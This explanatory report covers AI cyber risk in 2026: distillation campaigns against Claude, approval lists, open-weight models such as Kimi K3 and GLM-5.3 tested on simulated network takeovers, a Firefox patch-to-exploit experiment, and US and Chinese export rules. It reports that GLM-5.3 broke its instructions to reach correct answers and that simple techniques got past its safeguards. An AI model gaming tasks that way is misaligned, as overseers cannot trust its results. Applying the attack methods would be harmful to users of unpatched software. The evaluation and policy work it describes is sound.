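Anthropic's rules prohibited both the customer and the activity, but the group gained access anyway. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could still see what the group was doing and close its accounts.

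The method has since spread. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes similar operations by Russian spies, criminals and people working alone. All of these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and no attempts to distill Mythos.

This is some evidence that the approval list and Fable 5's safeguards kept Anthropic's strongest models away from attackers. It is limited because the company can report only the misuse it detects, and Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of the nine months covered. A China-linked group also reportedly had access to Mythos. The government has not confirmed this, but if true, it would count against the claim that these controls worked.

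### Stolen weights

A thief who stole the weights would have the whole model without having to train a student model on its outputs. Bengio and colleagues doubted that AI data centers could keep out the best-resourced attackers.

The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese companies did not have the weights of the models they were copying, because a company with Claude's weights would have little need to collect 151 million answers. This doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence agency, which would have good reason to keep the theft secret and might not share the weights with companies.

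### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic can require identification when an account shows signs of abuse, such as resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, but it doesn't ask every customer for it. If the customer doesn't comply, Anthropic bans the account. In February it tightened its checks on accounts for students and teachers, security researchers and startups, the types that resellers had exploited most.

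An identity check catches people who open accounts under invented names, and it makes running thousands of accounts more expensive. It is much less effective against someone using a real customer's account. In one case in the September report, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks, and an identity check on that company would have found nothing wrong.

The burden of screening on honest users depends mostly on how many of them there are. 杨 (2026), a Chinese news report titled *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, gives a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent for Anthropic's newest defenses against distillation. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 25,000 of them fraudulent. If it flags 99 percent of the fraudulent users and 0.1 percent of the honest ones for an identity check, it would flag about 24,750 fraudulent users and 100,000 honest ones, or about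 four honest users for every fraudulent one.

That is probably tolerable if the honest users only have to show a passport to carry on. Checking everyone would be far more intrusive. At two minutes each, 100 million users would spend a total of about 380 years proving who they are, and some would have no document the company accepts. The company would also have to protect a huge collection of identity records.

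With a list of only a hundred organizations, the developer can spend days checking each one, look into its owners, sign a contract with it and learn what its normal use looks like. The developer still has to rely on each organization to control its own staff and suppliers, and Mythos Preview's approval list reportedly failed at this point on the first day. The developer can check a hundred customers this carefully only because it has turned everyone else away.

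### Defenses against copying

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the part of an answer most valuable for training. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

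That is a large reduction, but the campaigns were also very large. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90 percent would leave 15 million, more than MiniMax's total in the February report. Cutting them by 99 percent would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and the Shanghai project used only about 5,000 answers.

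Hiding a model's reasoning may also protect it less than developers hoped. Javaheri and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that show users only a summary of their reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained with the help of those summaries improved about as much as those trained on full reasoning. The paper came out in September, before Anthropic announced its latest defenses, so it doesn't show how well those work.

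Copiers blocked by one model's safeguards can also switch to a less protected model. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities but gave up because of its safeguards. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

### What the US government has done

American law had no obvious way to stop this kind of copying. Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Distillation itself isn't illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, but those terms are hard to enforce against a company in China that uses false names.

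The US government has mostly relied on warnings and advice. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the copying with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and said some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

The September advisory recommends that AI companies watch for suspicious accounts and share what they learn with one another and with cloud providers. Sharing would help in cases like Zhipu's, where the copier moved between companies.

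The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it. The benefit is also doubtful. Javaheri and colleagues tested a defense that alters a teacher model's answers in this way before a student model trains on them. Versions that reduced the teacher's own performance by 10 or 30 percent made the student worse at first, but reinforcement learning then removed almost all of the damage. Only a version that cut the teacher's performance by 86 percent, too much for anyone to pay for the model, had a lasting effect.

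Stronger measures were still proposals in late 2026:

- **The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.** Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass this House bill, which was still pending in mid-November. Hansen argues that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely.
- **Federal guidance.** A bipartisan House bill from October would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.
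- **The Entity List.** The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to this list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology. Axios reported in August that officials had considered this for Chinese AI companies, but they had not done it by mid-October, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, notes.

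Adding these companies to the Entity List would probably do little to stop the copying directly, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to them and they get access through resellers and false accounts. A listing would matter more as a punishment, since it could cut a company like Alibaba off from other American technology. It would also risk retaliation. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese AI companies.

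Chip controls also limit distillation, because a company needs chips to train and run the student model. Anthropic sees this as another reason to keep the controls. But the controls can't stop a company from collecting a closed model's answers, and training on a few million answers takes far less computing than pre-training a model. They would therefore do most to slow companies that don't yet have a strong model to use as the student, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot already have one.

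## Kimi K3 and the open-weight models that no approval list covers

Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at first only as a hosted service. On July 27 the company published the full weights on Hugging Face (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), and it doesn't choose who may download them.

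The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Using only the active parameters reduces the computation for each answer, but the hardware still has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200s, with no room left for the computation itself. Even a well-equipped hobbyist would have to rent computing power to use K3, which a hospital or a criminal gang could also do.

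### The assessment of July 23

Four days before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which relies on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each vulnerability into an attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. An early stage is making the program crash. Later the model has to read and change memory that should be off limits, and the top stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports 16 graded capabilities in all.

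The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. The test measures whether a model can plan a long attack and keep going when something fails.

| Result | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open model) | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
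|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network takeovers | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did better than any earlier open model but much worse than the best closed ones, especially at the most dangerous stage. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if Moonshot distilled K3 mostly from models with safeguards, because those models would have refused to write exploits for K3 to learn from.

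K3's single complete takeover matters more than its average suggests, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one takeover about 65 percent of the time. On a real network, though, early failures would probably alert someone. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access.

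Only three months earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the same simulation. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results. Ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos Preview's three successes reflect more ability than K3's one. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least that much nearly 30% of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence that K3 was still behind.

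The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone no developer has approved, K3's practical disadvantage is therefore smaller than the table shows, and K3 may sometimes be more useful. K3's overall cyber score, which the assessment uses to compare models over time, has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone, while theirs draw on many more tasks.

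### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3 led the open models for about a month. On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable that the company withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. This was in effect an approval list, and it lasted about as long as the 13-day previews of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4.

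Then anyone could download the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's. At one byte each, the parameters would fit in the memory of three H200s, whereas K3 needs dozens of chips, which keeps many people from running it.

Anthropic's researchers now think the head start it gave defenders in April is over. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.3 earlier in September and ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight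 model.

Moonshot responded on October 24 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 but much more reinforcement learning. The company promised to release the weights by November 4. In a blog post that Maier (2026) discusses in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it described how it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before the release.

Even after the reduction, the model could still take over simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than "The Last Ones". One of them, a small company network called Doing Life, has real-time antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro took over that network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s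 Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Moonshot's changes may still have made the model worse at writing exploits, because taking over a network also depends on planning and using ordinary hacking tools well.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same standard tools and that AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards. K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it and refused nothing. The simulations again had no human defenders, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't show a model could break into a well-defended network.

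So by December an open model had matched Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks, assuming Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 is at least comparable to its predecessor. Mythos Preview became famous for finding thousands of unknown flaws in important software, and the evidence that an open model has matched it at that is weaker. The best closed models had also improved. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both taken over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do.

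### Why estimates of the lag differ

AISI's July estimate put open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and in December it judged that the gap had broadly held. Other measurements fall in the same range, but they differ by enough to matter to a defender with a few months' work to finish:

| Open model | What the test measured | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
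| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests of general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber tests | Frontier models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

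In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was three months further behind the frontier on simulated networks than on short tasks. Each short task tests a single skill, such as working out what a compiled program does, and the model gets five attempts. Attacking a network requires many skills in the right order. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble following a long plan. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the network estimate as weaker evidence.

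The measured lag also depends on the range of subjects tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model to one from December 2025 on general ability and to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* calculates the lag using an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines several cyber tests, so a strong result on one of them counts for less.

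Even a single test can support two estimates of K3's lag, because closed models improve in jumps. On "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. K3 averaged 17. When its weights came out, K3 was more than five months behind Opus 4.6, the closest match, but less than four months behind Mythos Preview, the first closed model to beat its score. K3 scored zero on arbitrary code execution in V8, so that test can't show how far behind it was.

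The length of the head start also depends on the starting date. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5 but seven months after Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos Preview. Seven months is probably the right figure for judging Project Glasswing on network attacks, but GLM-5.3 suggests the head start was less than five months for building exploits.

All these estimates may be slightly too long, because testers rarely tune an open model for peak performance, and AISI says it didn't try to. A determined attacker with the weights could train the model further on hacking, which nobody outside the developer can do with a closed model's weights.

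### How much the open model did by itself

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack all six versions of the Firefox browser that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. For every version, the model built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who loaded it and send that file to the attacker. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

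GLM-5.3 started with a large hint, because Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and the changed lines show roughly where a flaw is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, explains that Mozilla tries to disguise these fixes by describing them as ordinary improvements. The researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and gave it the current browser, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the release day. Without further help, the model worked out which changes concerned security, chose the flaws and decided how to combine them.

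Combining them was the hard part. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 gained control over some of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file. It diagnosed its crashes, gave up on approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. Against the most recent versions, it also used a second vulnerability that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that one on October 27, after the researchers reported it.

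People contributed the strategy and a good deal of preparation. Each of the six successful attacks cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including building a realistic offline setup and running preliminary tests. A criminal would have to repeat some of that other work, but perhaps not all of it, because the general approach is now public. The researchers spent a similar amount attacking Chrome and failed.

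This is less than Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, which found flaws without a published fix to guide it. But an attacker doesn't need to find flaws unaided. Each time Glasswing's partners fix a flaw in public source code, the fix gives a clue to anyone with an open model, who can use it against people who haven't installed the update. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a fix published just after one release could leave users exposed for five days or more.

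Other comparisons suggest that the restricted model matters less and the tools around it matter more. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle, a security company, also claimed that its AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests, but Aisle sells that system and so is not a neutral judge. If its claim is right, much of the ability comes from the software that directs a model, divides up the work and checks the results, and restricting one model would do little to contain that ability.

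High test scores also don't reflect the human work involved in finding new vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5. But the benchmark gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks for an input that triggers it, which, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out, is different from finding a vulnerability. When the CyberGym team looked for unknown flaws, they got 759 crashes, which people had to sort through to confirm nine new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes.

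GLM-5.3 also cheats sometimes. The security company Irregular saw it complete multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions to reach the right answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That kind of success may not carry over to a real target. The Firefox attacks are more convincing because a stolen file is hard to fake.

### The argument for resilience

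Some security writers conclude that governments should stop trying to restrict models and work instead on making software and networks harder to attack. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* adds that an open model may be more useful to criminals than a stronger closed one, because they can run it in private. Most criminal groups depend on breaking in, staying hidden, moving between machines and sorting what they steal, not on one brilliant exploit. A model that is fairly good at all of these tasks could let a few people run many attacks at once. If the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had used its own copy of an open model, no developer would have been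 monitoring how it was used.

Gomes makes the wider claim that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative makes the danger harder to see, because people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey shows how easily people get around a ban at work, but it is weak evidence about attackers. Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips to verify what they are running, and subsidizing access to monitored cloud services. This is also a form of restriction, and the chips already in use would remain a problem for years because they lack the checks.

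An attacker who moves from a closed model to an open one loses some capability. In July that meant using a model that reached step 17 of the simulated attack instead of step 28. But open models are often much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three. With enough poorly defended targets, cheap attempts may make up for a lower success rate.

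The best argument for resilience is that ordinary precautions still work against most of these attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March that attacks by the models then available were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Installing updates promptly and monitoring the network makes a hospital safer whether attackers use an open model, a closed model or no AI at all.

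Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, release them faster, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers develop the code in public, and it may eventually stop helping. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out a fix by comparing compiled versions of Windows, without seeing the source code.

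### What a few months are worth

The usual reply is that resilience takes time, and restriction is one way to get it. The repair figures from Anthropic's programs suggest that a four-month lead is useful to a company with engineers to spare but much less useful to volunteer maintainers. Restriction and resilience also compete less than their supporters suggest, since a government can restrict a new model for a few months and pay for repairs in that time.

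Restriction may also delay the most dangerous abilities longest. Open models acquired simple skills first. In July, K3 could complete the early stages of an exploit but never managed to run arbitrary code in V8, while the best closed models did so about half the time. In October, GLM-5.3 could steal a file through Firefox but failed against Chrome. If attacks on the hardest targets would also do the most damage, the months when only closed models can exploit those targets matter more than the average lag suggests.

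Still, Moonshot needed only about three months to go from K3 to a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. Martin reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, including the models that took over Zero Energy.

According to Zhang, one reason for caution about each new release is that defenders have to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Early polling suggests that many experts expect AI to favor attackers in the short term.

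People also disagree about how much harm an early release would have done. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". At the time of his argument, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without an obvious catastrophe. Then a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", affected widely used software such as GitLab, and reported hacks increased.

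*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stands by the argument, though Lambert is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Lambert expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software but still thinks people will muddle through. The Firefox attack, for instance, works only if the attacker can get people to visit the page. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, but one month is a short test. Attackers need time to build tools around a new model, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. Black October doesn't settle the question either, because defenders find critical flaws as well as attackers.

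### Washington's options against Chinese models

The voluntary US review framework does not cover open-weight models, so any action against Chinese ones has to come from outside it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. A measure against one company would therefore leave out at least six others.

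On August 17, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. OpenAI has evidence for that concern from its own models, but it also competes with cheap open models.

Axios lists several measures that officials have considered:

- **Hosting rules.** An executive order that the administration considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach that resulted.
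- **The Entity List.** Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a license. But the list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, and someone who downloads a published file sends the company nothing.
- **Supply-chain rules.** These would fit the problem better, because they can restrict what American businesses use.
- **An official warning.** The National Security Agency and the White House's cybersecurity office considered advising people against Chinese models.

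Most of these measures would apply to law-abiding Americans. That is reasonable if the worry is that a Chinese model has hidden weaknesses, or that American companies will come to depend on it. But the measures would do almost nothing to stop a criminal in another country who already has the weights. They could also hurt defenders, whom Fasano and colleagues acknowledge GLM-5.3 can help. A small hospital that can't get onto Anthropic's or OpenAI's lists might hire a local security firm that uses the model to look for flaws. If the firm rented the model from an American cloud company, hosting liability would probably end that arrangement.

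Doing nothing also has a downside. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the administration's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious one, though limiting it would do far more to keep criminals from running K3 than from running GLM-5.3. The United States can't make Moonshot or Z.ai withhold the weights of their next models, but China can, and in October it proposed its own limits on releasing them.

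## China's draft export controls on model weights, October 2026

In June 2026, Chinese officials began closed-door talks about their developers' best models, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access, including to unreleased models, according to Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Xi Jinping's July speech didn't settle the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that it encouraged open source in one passage and called for AI to be secure and controllable in the next.

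The proposal that came out on October 16 was much closer to light registration than to a ban.

### What Announcement No. 48 does

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. The first of its two parts is a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until November 15.

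The second part took effect at once. Exporters must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting a technology on the draft list, and those whose exports have already begun must register too. This applies when an exporter transfers ownership to a foreign party, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The exporter must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

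The announcement describes registration as a filing and gives no grounds for refusing one. However, the ministry can demand registration in other cases by sending a notice, a milder version of the US Commerce Department's "is informed" letters.

No final catalogue had appeared by early December, three weeks after the comment period closed, so the bans and license requirements were still proposals. Registration remained mandatory because that rule applies until the revised catalogue takes effect.

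### The thresholds

The technical criteria appear in two Chinese sources, the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) and *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

| Technology | Export would need a license | Export would be banned |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten, or training on "important data" | Training on "core data" |
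| Agents | Performance above set levels | The same performance, in agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work |
| Cyber tools | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code |
| Chips and clusters | Design of AI chips; fast connections for large clusters | None |

A large model needs to meet only one of the criteria. The compute figure is the same one the United States chose for its own control on weights in 2025. In Chinese law, "core data" is the most sensitive national information, and "important data" is a broader, less sensitive category. The data rules apply to models of any size, so a small model trained on a ministry's files could face an export ban while a much stronger model needed only a license.

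An agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It would need a license if it passed any one of three tests:

- **Planning.** It can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of the steps.
- **Teamwork.** It can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, without taking more than twice as long as a single agent, and with 85 percent consistency.
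- **Tools.** It can work with at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeed 90 percent of the time when it has to combine three or more.

These figures are precise, but they depend heavily on which tasks the tester picks. They are also less demanding than they look. An agent that completes each step 90 percent of the time, with independent failures, will finish a 20-step task only about 12 percent of the time.

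### A model with 2.8 trillion parameters

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a new model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any given token. Suppose also that it uses 30 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual approximation, training takes

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is less than a fifth of the compute threshold. The developer would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. But 2.8 trillion parameters is well above the limit of 2 trillion, so exporting the model would need a license anyway.

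The parameter test therefore covers large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time, such as K3, while the compute test covers smaller models that use all of them. A model with 500 billion parameters, all active, would pass 10²⁶ operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

A developer could stay under both limits by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit the American export rules of 2022. The ranking test makes this harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong counts it among the global top ten, so DeepSeek would need a license to export it if the company had not already published the weights.

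Unlike a fixed threshold, the ranking also adjusts as models improve. But a Chinese model can drop out of the top ten because American companies release better ones, and if American models took all ten places, no Chinese model would meet this test. Much depends on whose ranking counts and whether three versions of one model take up three places, and neither account covers these points. The ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the list, so it could also raise the fixed thresholds eventually.

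### Weights that are not yet public

The draft does not apply to technology that is already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3's weights are therefore exempt despite their size. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 notes that it is not exempt because it is a closed model.

A model is not public until the developer releases its weights, even if the release is planned for next week. According to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business magazine Caixin (财新), the rule does not cover models that developers have already released, and future open releases would qualify for an automatic license. The ministry's spokesperson said that such licenses would come more or less as soon as the exporter filed, in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by CCTV's news service (央视新闻).

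Even with automatic licenses, the government would learn of each major release in advance, and it could later stop granting licenses automatically. It has no comparable power over K3, which people have already downloaded. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, likewise argues that Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow now but is making clear that it can.

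The draft also treats publishing a model more leniently than giving it to a single customer. Baidu could expect an automatic license if it published ERNIE 5.0, but it would have to apply for an ordinary one to install a private copy at a bank in Jakarta. The American framework of 2025 also favored publication. In China's case the preference looks deliberate, since the ministry says it wants to support open source.

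Two kinds of model are harder to classify. A model trained on core data presumably could not be exported even as an open release, because the automatic license covers only restricted technology, not banned technology. New versions of public models are also difficult. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, is K3 with further training, and it is unclear how much further training would make a public model count as a new, unpublished one. The American framework, by contrast, gave a figure for this.

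### Service and transfer

The ministry defines an export as a transfer of restricted technology from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad therefore counts, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license. Letting foreigners use the same model through an API, a website or an app does not count as an export. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek and could continue to.

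The US government took the opposite view in June, when its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export.

China's rule assumes that the capability is in the weights and in the knowledge of how to make them. A foreign company with its own copy of the weights no longer needs the developer's permission to use the model, whereas a customer of the hosted version can lose access at any time. The US Commerce Department took roughly the same position in its advice on cloud computing from 2009 to 2014 and in its 2025 control on weights.

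The June order is based on the assumption that a model's capability lies in what it does for its users. There is also good evidence for this, since the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 worked through a hosted model and never needed the weights.

China's draft is far easier to enforce than the American order. Chinese officials have to watch a few dozen companies that might sign a contract or publish a file, whereas the American order required Anthropic to know the nationality of every user. But the draft doesn't address misuse of a hosted model, or a foreign competitor copying one by collecting its answers. Hogue-Spears explains that China's 2023 generative AI measures regulate services offered to the Chinese public, so a hosted model that a Chinese company offered only to foreigners would apparently fall outside both sets of rules.

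The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions of restricted models that run on a user's own device. This makes the distinction between service and transfer less clear, because such a version puts a copy of some weights abroad. The spokesperson did not say how small a model must be to count as lightweight, and compressed models that run on ordinary hardware keep improving.

### Security, bargaining and Manus

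The ministry's spokesperson cited security as the reason for the revision, saying that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese leaders fear American attacks on their networks, much as American officials fear Chinese ones.

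Security concerns explain the entries on cyber tools and protected data, but they are a weak explanation for the treatment of large models. If the ministry were mainly worried about dangerous people getting hold of a model like K3, it would be unlikely to promise an automatic license for publishing K3's successor worldwide.

Others see the draft as a move against Washington. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as the latest attempt to limit transfers of tools that matter to US-China competition. The timing fits this reading. 财新 reported that the two governments had agreed in late September to set up a dialogue on AI, and the power to cut off open models would be useful in such talks. 玉渊谭天 is fairly open about a related aim, giving China more say over international rules for technology. But nothing public ties the draft to a particular American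 concession.

The text best fits the view that Beijing wants to keep its AI companies and their technology Chinese. Manus, a Chinese startup that made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. 荣 thinks the case was a major reason for the new controls.

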